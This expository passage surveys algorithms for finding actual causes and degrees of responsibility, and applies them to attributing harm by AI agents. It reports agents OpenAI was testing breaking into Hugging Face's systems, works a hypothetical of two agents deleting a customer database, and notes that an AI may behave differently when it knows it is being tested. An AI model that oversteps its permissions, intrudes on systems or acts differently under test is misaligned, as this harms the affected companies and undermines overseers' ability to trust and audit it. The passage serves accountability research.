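In the 2020 test, ILPwhy handled the largest artificial model but ran out of memory on a smaller theft model. Ibrahim and Pretschner point to the more complex semantics of the theft models. In the equations above, each suspect's success depends on the failure of every earlier suspect, so two 650-suspect lists together contain about 422,000 such dependencies, and each dependency becomes at least one clause for the solver. By comparison, a binary tree with 4,095 variables has only 4,094 links.

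Neural networks are a more extreme case. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) looks for all minimal causes of a network's prediction when the network's inputs themselves influence one another. In the main test, the network had four hidden layers with 256, 128, 64 and 32 units. The number of variables in the causal model ranged from 6 to 34:

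| Method | Largest size at which every run finished | Smallest size at which every run timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | 28 | 34 |
| Brute force | 20 | 22 |
| Integer linear programming | none | 10 |

Branch and bound, the paper's own method, rules out whole groups of possibilities at once. With 20 variables, its median time was 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for brute force. Integer linear programming, which ILPwhy applied to thousands of variables, timed out on one run with only six, probably because an integer program has to describe the network as well as the causal model. The network has more than 43,000 connections between its hidden layers alone, so the number of variables in the causal model reflects very little of this work.

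The problem is much easier when an equation is a *read-once* formula, in which each variable occurs only once. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) gives an exact method for these formulas that computes every variable's degree of responsibility in time proportional to the length of the formula, provided the variables do not affect one another.

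The method makes two passes. The first works upward and counts how many variables must change to reverse each part of the formula. In Y = (A ∨ B) ∧ C, with every variable equal to 1, reversing A ∨ B takes two changes, because both A and B must become 0, while reversing C takes one. The second pass works downward and counts how many other variables must change before each variable becomes decisive. For C the count is zero, so its degree of responsibility is 1. A and B each become decisive only after the other changes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

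When a formula repeats variables, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues fall back on the full truth table, which doubles in length with each additional variable. The formula for a majority vote repeats variables because each vote counts toward many different majorities.

### How many causes there are to list

Even a small model can have an enormous number of causes. Suppose n voters chose the winner and m votes are enough to win. If k of the n voters switch sides, n − k votes remain, and the winner loses once n − k is less than m. The smallest k that achieves this is n − m + 1. Any set of that many supporters is therefore a cause of the victory, and no other set of supporters is, because smaller sets don't change the result and larger ones aren't minimal. The number of causes is

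n! / ((n − m + 1)! (m − 1)!)

which is the number of ways to choose n − m + 1 voters from n. With eleven voters in total and six votes needed, it grows with the margin of victory:

| Result | Voters in each cause | Number of causes |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 2 | 21 |
| 8–3 | 3 | 56 |
| 9–2 | 4 | 126 |
| 10–1 | 5 | 252 |
| 11–0 | 6 | 462 |

An outcome can have very many causes even in a small model. A unanimous vote has 352,716 causes with 21 voters and about 300 million with 31. The model with 31 voters has only 32 variables, one for each vote and one for the result, which is about a third as many as the model of the Überlingen collision has.

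Checking one of these sets is still easy. For a set of six voters in the 11–0 election, the first count has all six votes switched, and the winner should lose. Six more counts each restore one of those votes, and the winner should win again every time. If restoring any single vote is enough, restoring several is too, so no smaller set needs a separate test. Holding other votes fixed makes no difference, since no voter influences another. The check therefore takes seven counts, or 52 for a set of 51 voters in a 101–0 election. The number of counts grows linearly with the size of the set, while the length of the list grows exponentially.

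The number of causes becomes very large when an outcome had many contributors and needed only about half of them. It is smaller at the extremes. If any single vote would have been enough (m = 1), the outcome is overdetermined but has only one cause, which is all n voters together, as with the lightning and the dropped match. If every vote was needed (m = n), each voter alone is a cause, so there are n causes.

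A user who wants degrees of responsibility may not need a list of all the causes. Suppose an outcome occurs if both members of at least one pair act, so that Y = (A₁ ∧ B₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ B₂) ∨ …, and that all 60 people in 30 pairs acted. To prevent the outcome, one person in every pair would have had to refrain. There are two choices for each pair, so there are 2³⁰ causes, or over a billion. But the formula is read-once, so the two-pass method of Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues would find almost immediately that everyone's degree of responsibility is 1/30.

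The benchmark barely tests tools on long lists of causes. In the theft model, only the first suspect to decrypt the key and the first to steal a decrypted copy can be involved in a cause of the loss. Working through the equations gives at most 30 causes apart from the loss itself, each with at most three variables, whether there are three suspects or 650. The ASP tool's times on the theft models therefore show that it can find a few causes among thousands of variables, but not how long it would take to list millions.

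### More values, more time steps and incomplete rules

Variables with many values are a problem for ASP systems because of *grounding*, the step that writes out each rule for every combination of its variables' values. If Z = X + Y, and X and Y each range over 1,000 numbers, grounding can produce a million copies of that equation, and a third such input would raise that to a billion. Özcan and colleagues plan to look at solvers such as clingcon, which handle arithmetic without writing out every case.

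TrAC's table of combinations grows with the number of values each variable has, but the number of tests does not. Woydt and colleagues' conclusion that the computation TrAC needs does not depend on the number of values is therefore true only of the tests. If a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome, there are at most about 3ᵃ tests, because each of these variables is in the suspected cause, in the contingency set or in neither. For 14 variables, that is 4.8 million tests. The table already limits the method in binary models. Fifteen binary variables have 32,768 combinations, and fifteen variables with four values each have over a billion.

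Unrolling a system with feedback also multiplies its size. A system with only 80 variables reaches 8,000 after 100 steps.

A different difficulty arises when the rules don't fully determine what happens. *Model Checking Causality* (de Lima and Lorini, 2024) presents a logic for such cases. In its example, several researchers write a paper together and submit it to a conference or a workshop. The conference accepts only high-quality papers, but it doesn't have to accept every one. Even if we know everything the researchers did, the rules may allow either acceptance or rejection, so a claim about what *must* happen has to cover every result the rules allow.

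A SAT solver checks only whether *some* combination of values makes a formula true. De Lima and Lorini therefore use *quantified Boolean formulas* (QBFs), which can also require something to hold for *every* value of a variable. A question such as "is there an intervention after which the paper is rejected whatever else happens?" needs both kinds of quantifier, as does the updated HP definition of 2005.

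The drawback is that checking formulas of this logic is a harder problem. De Lima and Lorini prove that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. They conjecture that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Most examples in the literature don't nest one claim about necessity inside another, and for these the problem drops to Σ₂ᴾ, which is still one level above the modified definition's AC2.

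Their program converts the QBF into a decision diagram, a compact graph that represents all solutions at once. With 256 co-authors and 260 true-or-false statements, it took 5.3 seconds on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. However, it was checking whether one author's hard work and the choice of the workshop were together enough to guarantee acceptance, with neither superfluous. This is a question about sufficiency and does not involve a contingency set.

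Their definition of actual cause, which applies only when the rules are equations, would be much harder to run at that size. As printed, it is a long disjunction listing every contingency set with every possible setting. For a single suspected event and n other variables, its version of AC2 has 2 × 3ⁿ parts, which is 162 for Suzy's throw and about 7 billion with 20 other variables. The figure of 260 statements is therefore weak evidence of how large a model the program could search for actual causes.

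### Approximate algorithms

When an exact answer takes too long, a user may accept an incomplete one. *Searching for Actual Causes* describes a *beam search* that needs only to run the model. It starts by changing one variable at a time. If the outcome still occurs, it scores how close each attempt came to preventing it, keeps the best few and extends each by changing one more variable or holding one more fixed. A larger beam size, the number of attempts kept, makes the search more complete but slower. The user has to supply the scoring rule, and the paper gives no general method for finding a good one.

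On 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, a beam search of width four found the complete and correct list of causes in 59% of cases. It needed a median of 148 model runs, compared with 1,342 for an exhaustive search. Keeping every attempt but stopping after five interventions raised the share to 95%, with 935 runs.

A second algorithm works backward from the outcome and needs to know which variables feed into which. It first searches among the outcome's direct inputs, then replaces the causes it finds with their own inputs. In the rock-throwing story, it finds Suzy's hit, with Billy's miss held fixed, and then traces the hit back to her throw. *Searching for Actual Causes* proves that the exact version of this search returns precisely the causes under the modified HP definition, although Woydt and colleagues say that these algorithms come with no guarantee. The search took 0.02, 0.15 and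 1.23 seconds to list all causes in theft models with 25, 58 and 113 variables.

The beam search did much worse on these models once there were five or more suspects. The backward search suits them because their causes are small and few. But on random models whose causes were all single events, the backward search needed more runs than the forward search.

Another experiment in the paper changed the map of which variables feed into which. Adding up to two false inputs per variable left every answer correct but roughly doubled the work. Leaving out up to one true input per variable cut the share of correct answers to 40%, and leaving out up to two cut it to 14%. Someone unsure whether one variable affects another should therefore include the link when using the backward search.

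The same algorithms can handle chance by running each intervention many times. In the main test with random errors, an intervention counted as preventing the outcome if the outcome occurred in fewer than 65% of runs, so an event can qualify as a cause even if the outcome would still have been more likely than not without it. The paper's adaptive sampling method, which adds runs only for borderline cases, needed up to 37% fewer runs than running every intervention a fixed number of times.

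*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also replaces a full search with random sampling. On a family of artificial problems, with a limit of 60 minutes for each size, exact enumeration timed out at about 17 variables, while sampling reached between 73 and 145. Sampling attributed the outcome correctly in more than 85% of cases up to about 60 variables. But the paper compares sampling only with plain enumeration of subsets, and the solver-based tools handle far more than 17 variables without approximating. Sampling has a clearer advantage where those tools don't apply, as in the paper's epidemic model, in which two policies interact over time and the but-for test cannot separate their effects.

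Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues approximate degrees of responsibility instead of causes. Their program, B-ReX, divides the variables into blocks, estimates the responsibility of each block and then subdivides the blocks that matter. They tested it on neural networks trained to compute random Boolean formulas with 3 to 10 variables, and compared its scores with the exact ones using a measure that is 0 when the two agree perfectly. For ten-variable formulas that included "not" and "exclusive or", B-ReX was off by 0.072, the best of the methods tested. Integrated Gradients was off by 0.105, and Shapley values, a widely used way of dividing credit among inputs, by 0.269. The exact scores could be computed only because the formulas were so small.

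## Checking a harm done by AI agents

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, look after a company's files, and both send a command to delete the same customer database. A single permission, P, allows either command to run. A's command arrives first and deletes the database, which leaves nothing for B's command to delete. Let AH and BH stand for "A's command deletes the database" and "B's command deletes the database", and let L stand for the loss. The equations are

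AH = A ∧ P
BH = B ∧ P ∧ ¬AH
L = AH ∨ BH

and the context sets A, B and P to 1. This is the rock-throwing story with a permission added, and one can solve it by hand in the same way:

| Intervention | A | B | P | AH | BH | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A ← 0, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
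| P ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's command is a cause of the loss. If we change only A, B's command deletes the database instead. But BH was actually 0, and if we also hold it at 0, the loss does not occur. The permission is also a cause and needs no contingency set, since neither command can run without it. B's command is not a cause, because as long as A and P keep their actual values, A's command deletes the database whatever B does.

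These verdicts don't settle who is to blame. The permission has a degree of responsibility of 1 and A's command only 1/2, yet the administrator who granted the permission may have followed normal procedure. B did exactly what A did, and its degree of responsibility is 0 only because its command arrived later. Chockler and Halpern also defined a *degree of blame*, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations that were possible as far as the agent knew. If each command was equally likely to arrive first and neither agent could tell which would, each agent's responsibility was equally likely to be 1/2 or 0, so both have a degree of blame of 1/4. Calculating a degree of blame requires deciding what an AI agent knew before it acted, which the causal model doesn't include.

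### The size of a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. The size of a causal model of these events would depend on how finely one divides them:

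| One variable for each | Variables | Share of the largest benchmark model |
|---|---|---|
| participant in the intrusion | about 700 | 9% |
| agent | about 1,200 | 15% |
| message or file | over 70,000 | over 850% |

A model with one variable per message or file would be more than eight times as large as any that researchers have tested the HP tools on. Using one variable per agent instead would keep the model well within the tested range, but investigators could not use it to find which message led an agent to join.

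Even the smallest of these models could have too many causes to list. Suppose, for illustration, that any 10 of the 700 participants would have been enough. At least 691 of them would have had to stay out to prevent the intrusion, so every set of 691 participants is a cause. By the counting rule from the previous section, there are about 10²⁰ such sets, and printing them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. Each participant's degree of responsibility would be 1/691. That number is correct under the definition, but it doesn't measure whether one participant did more than another.

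The choice of tool would also affect the size of the encoding. The answer-set tool by Özcan and colleagues needs each equation written as a disjunction of conjunctions, and "at least 10 of 700" would take about 7 × 10²¹ conjunctions. An integer program can state the same equation as two inequalities, S ≥ 10·I and S ≤ 9 + 691·I, where S is the number of agents that take part and I is 1 if the intrusion succeeds and 0 otherwise.

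### The missing equations

Writing the equations is a bigger problem than size. Every variable needs one, and for an AI agent the equation must state what it would have done if it had received different messages. A language model computes its next words from the preceding text by arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, and usually chooses at random among the likely ones. That arithmetic is a formula in principle, but it relates numbers inside the network, and no solver can use it to work out whether an agent would still have sent a delete command. Integer programming already struggled with much smaller networks in the tests described in the previous section.

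One can run the language model again on altered text and see what happens. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for learned controllers. Its causal model contains only the controller's inputs and outputs, and a simulator determines the outcome.

### Reading the log for a decisive error

Rerunning agents is expensive, so much research on agent failures relies on reading the logs of finished runs. The standard test is Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each run, experts marked one agent and one step as responsible for the failure. The step is the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which replacing the agent's wrong action with a correct one would have made the run succeed.

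This is a but-for test with no contingency set, so it fails in cases of preemption. In the deletion example, correcting A's action does not save the database, because B's command then deletes it. Correcting B's action changes nothing. The only decisive error would be granting the permission, if the log includes that step. When two errors were both necessary for a failure, the rule picks the earlier one, whereas the HP definition counts each as a cause.

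Language models did badly on this task at first. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives about 14% as the best accuracy at finding the right step. Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial ones on short logs, which average 9 steps, and long logs, which average 29:

| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
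|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

The best model missed the labelled step in about half of the short logs and three fifths of the long ones. All the percentages for long logs are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 logs. Opus 4.8 would then lead Opus 5 there by a single log, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from the decimals. Finding the right agent is easier than finding the step, because one agent may be responsible for many steps.

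Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier identified the faulty step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 11% to 14%. They conclude that language models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They may be right, but some of the gap could come from patterns in how people chose or labelled the steps, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not.

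The labels are also uncertain. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and found the label doubtful in 14. In some of these, the agents tried several plans in turn, each with its own error. In others, one agent gave an impossible instruction and another responded by doing something unrelated, so both were at fault. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

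*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rejects the idea of a single decisive step. Three experts independently labelled 289 logs, and they disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers either order acceptable. The paper's benchmark keeps all the labels and ranks steps by how many experts chose them. Language models matched the experts' reasoning closely on this benchmark, and the paper concludes that the earlier low scores mostly reflect the use of a single label. Part of the improvement could come from accepting more than one answer, which makes any test easier.

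Causal models help explain why the experts disagree. An outcome can have several causes, so two experts who name different steps may both be right. They may also disagree about which action would have been correct, which means they are using different causal models of the same run. A better judge would not resolve either kind of disagreement.

### Failures with a known cause

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by creating the failures themselves. For the 12,326 failed runs in *Who&When Pro*, they replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted an error at one step and let the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure. The inserted error should therefore be a but-for cause, although an agent that chooses its words at random might also have failed without it. *AgenTracer* labels runs using a similar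 combination of replay and inserted faults.

Inserted errors can be easy to spot from superficial cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. Three general-purpose language models found the error in 56% to 59% of them. A simple word-based classifier found it in all 311, although it read each step separately and so could not detect contradictions between steps. In 310 of the runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error, with none in the later steps.

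Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error in place, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most 9. On another dataset, a word-based classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge could find the cause of a real incident.

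### Rerunning the agents with one step changed

DoVer, the debugging program by Ma and colleagues, tests its guesses about which step made a run fail. It splits the failed run into separate attempts, uses a language model to guess the faulty step in each, edits the plan or a message at that step, and lets the agents continue from there. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and 49% on mathematics problems with a different agent system. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same run, as one would expect if a failure has several causes.

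A successful repair can be weak evidence that the original step was wrong. A binary variable has only one alternative value, but an investigator can replace a message with any text, including text that contains the answer. If the run then succeeds, this shows only that the step could have prevented the failure. The agents might also have succeeded on a second try without any edit.

To replace a step, Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, keeps the earlier steps, runs the same language model again from that point, and lets the run continue, so nobody has to choose the replacement. After many repetitions, it compares how often the bad outcome occurs with what happened in the original run. An early step can appear important merely because rerunning it also reruns a later, decisive step. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which rerunning the model still makes a measurable difference.

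A second method in the program splits the credit between steps with Shapley values. In a synthetic test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and each went wrong in 30% of repetitions. The exact answer is 0.455 for each step, and the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Shah considers it double-counting to hold each step fully responsible. The degree of responsibility under the HP definition measures something different. Each step is a but-for cause with a degree of 1, and the degrees need not add up to 1.

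Neither of Shah's methods handles the two-agent deletion well. Suppose A acts before B and each sends the command in 90% of reruns. If both agents decide again, the database survives only when both refrain, which happens 1% of the time, so A's decision appears to make a difference of one percentage point. Shapley values split that point equally between A and B, although B's command did nothing, because the calculation uses only whether the database was lost, not which command deleted it. To find A's role, one has to stop A from sending the command and also keep B's command from working, as in the original run. This second intervention is the contingency set, and neither method searches for one.

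Shah tested the estimates only on synthetic models with known answers, and excludes tools with real side effects. Deleting a database is one such side effect, so an investigator would need a copy of the whole system to repeat the deletion.

A restored copy of an agent's environment may not behave like the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and followed a fixed script, without a language model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the position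 of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference. The final result of the task never changed in these tests. Nobody has measured how much such differences affect an agent run by a language model.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want any claim that an agent failed *because of* something in its history to come with a rerun from a saved state and a measurement of how faithfully that state reproduces the original run. They name four ways to change the history: correct an error in it, attribute the same text to a different speaker, replace it with neutral text of equal length, or insert an error. In all four, the files and programs around the agent stay as they were, so in HP terms the environment is in the contingency set. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a file can therefore be intact according to the corrected history but still damaged in reality. The agent may then react to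 the mismatch instead of the correction.

### Extracting a model from an attack tree

Instead of rerunning, investigators can get the equations from a model that engineers already have. An attack tree uses AND and OR gates to break an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. In *Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks*, Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues (2020) use such trees to build causal models for investigating employees. They argue that prevention often fails against insiders, who need wide access to do their jobs, so a company should at least be able to hold them accountable afterwards. The same argument applies to AI agents that need permission to change files.

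In the basic translation, each node of the tree becomes a variable, and the gate below it becomes that variable's equation. A tree for the deletion example would have "database deleted" at the top and, below an AND gate, "someone sends the command" and "the permission is in force". Copying the tree for each suspect gives A ∧ P and B ∧ P. The tree doesn't record whose command arrived first, so one has to add ¬AH to B's equation. The theft models in the benchmark contain conditions of the same kind.

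An attack tree includes only the routes its author thought of. If an agent deletes the database by a route that isn't in the tree, the equations give L = 0 although the database is gone. The check of AC1 then fails, so the investigator at least learns that the model is incomplete. The error is harder to notice when the tree contains a route that fits the logs but isn't the one the agent took.

The tree also doesn't describe how the agents influence each other. Suppose B sent its command only because A told it to, so that B = A. Without A's decision, neither command would have arrived, so A's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1. An investigator could test for this dependence by rerunning B many times without A's message, then add the result to the model as an equation that nobody could write by hand. If B still sends the command in some reruns, the model also needs an outside variable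 for chance. A solver could then search for the contingency sets that the reruns leave out.

Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, propose a type of model that may suit agents better. Each component has a rule for how it responds to the others, and an intervention replaces the rule instead of fixing one value. For an AI agent, this would mean changing its instructions or switching it to another language model.

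### From one past event to every possible one

All of these methods judge one past event in the single context that the logs supply. A company that has to decide whether an agent may take some action needs a stronger guarantee, that the action won't cause harm in any context the model allows.

For a single action in a binary model without loops, a SAT solver can check such a guarantee with one query. The derivation is this reference's own and extends HP2SAT's formula F. It uses two copies of the model, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world, which share the same context. Let X be the action and φ the harm, let V = E be the equation of a variable V, and let a prime mark the counterfactual copy. The query Q joins four requirements with "and":

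- V ↔ E for every variable, including X.
- X ∧ φ.
- ¬X′ ∧ ¬φ′.
- (V′ ↔ E′) ∨ (V′ ↔ V) for every variable except X.

The first two requirements express AC1 by describing a possible event in which the action and the harm both occur. The other two express AC2 as F does, except that the solver chooses the actual values together with the context instead of taking them from a past event. AC3 holds automatically for a single action.

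As with F, the variables that keep their actual values form the contingency set, so Q has a solution exactly when the action is a cause of the harm in some context. If the solver proves that Q has no solution, the action by itself never causes the harm in this model. For the largest benchmark model, Q would have about 16,400 variables, but no one has measured how long such a proof would take.

In the deletion example, let the context determine freely whether A and B send their commands and whether the permission is in force. To ask whether B's command could ever cause the loss, one sets X to B and φ to L. Q has a solution:

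| | A | B | P | AH | BH | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B did not cause the loss that day, but it could cause one on another day, because B's command deletes the database if A sends nothing. Now suppose the company restricts the permission to A's commands, so that BH is always 0. The database can then be lost only if A sends the command and P is in force. Neither condition depends on B, so both still hold in the counterfactual copy, and the database is lost there even without B's command. Q therefore has no solution, which proves the guarantee.

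The proof assumes that A ignores B. Without an equation for how A responds to B's messages, one can drop the requirement on A′ and let the solver choose its value. This can only add solutions, so if there are still none, the guarantee holds however A responds. In the example, the solver now finds a solution in which A sends the command in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual one, as would happen if B had persuaded A to send it. To get the guarantee, the company would have to keep B's messages from reaching A or limit what A can delete. This method doesn't need equations for the language models, but it rejects some safe arrangements.

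The query also misses joint causes. Suppose both agents react to the same signal, their commands arrive together, and either command is enough, so that L = (A ∨ B) ∧ P. Whenever A sends its command, so does B, so stopping only one of them never saves the database. Each agent passes the query, although together they destroy the data. Guaranteeing that an action is never even *part* of a cause also requires checking minimality, which needs an "exists" followed by a "for all" and is beyond a single SAT query. A simpler and stricter test keeps only the first two requirements of Q. If they have no solution, the action and the harm never occur together, so the action cannot contribute to the harm. But this test also forbids an action that merely coincides with a harm from another source.

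### What harm adds to causation

So far φ has been an outcome that someone calls harmful. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines when an action harms a particular person. The definition uses a number for how good each outcome is for that person, and a chosen default level. An action harms the person if the outcome is below the default and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

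The causal part deals with preemption. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, A's command did harm, since the HP definition counts it as a cause. A simpler account would define harm as leaving people worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that account, A's command did no harm, because B's command would have deleted the database anyway.

The default separates harming someone from failing to help. Suppose an agent that books travel overlooks a discount, and the customer pays the normal price. The oversight caused the customer to pay more than necessary, but if the normal price is the default, it did no harm. Similarly, if customers had asked the company to erase their data, deletion could be the default for them, and A's command would have caused the loss without harming them. The default cannot be computed. Someone must choose it before a solver can use it, so people who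 agree on every equation may still disagree about whether an agent did harm.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should come with proofs of this general kind. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The two-copy query is a very small example. Its equations are the world model, "B's command never causes the loss" is the specification, and the SAT solver is the verifier.

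The main argument for proofs is that tests cover only the situations someone tried. An AI system may meet a situation that no tester thought of, or behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A proof covers every situation in the model. A small separate program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust whoever produced it, even if that was another AI system. If an equation in an explicit model is wrong, critics can also point to it, which they can't do with the numbers inside a neural network.

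The objection is that the proof then depends entirely on the model being accurate. Suppose B also holds an old password that lets it delete files without the permission. If the model leaves this out, the proof that B can't cause the loss is still valid for the model, but B can delete the database anyway. Small omissions can matter a great deal, as they did for the backward search in the previous section. A company can list the permissions in its own computer system, but it is much harder to write equations for customers, competitors and other companies' agents, and many of the harms people fear most from AI involve them.

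Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that building the world model is a major technical challenge, and they allow for models that include probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that considers many possible explanations of the available data and blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. This approach relies less on any single model being right, but it replaces the proof with an estimate, which would still be too low if none of the explanations included the old password.
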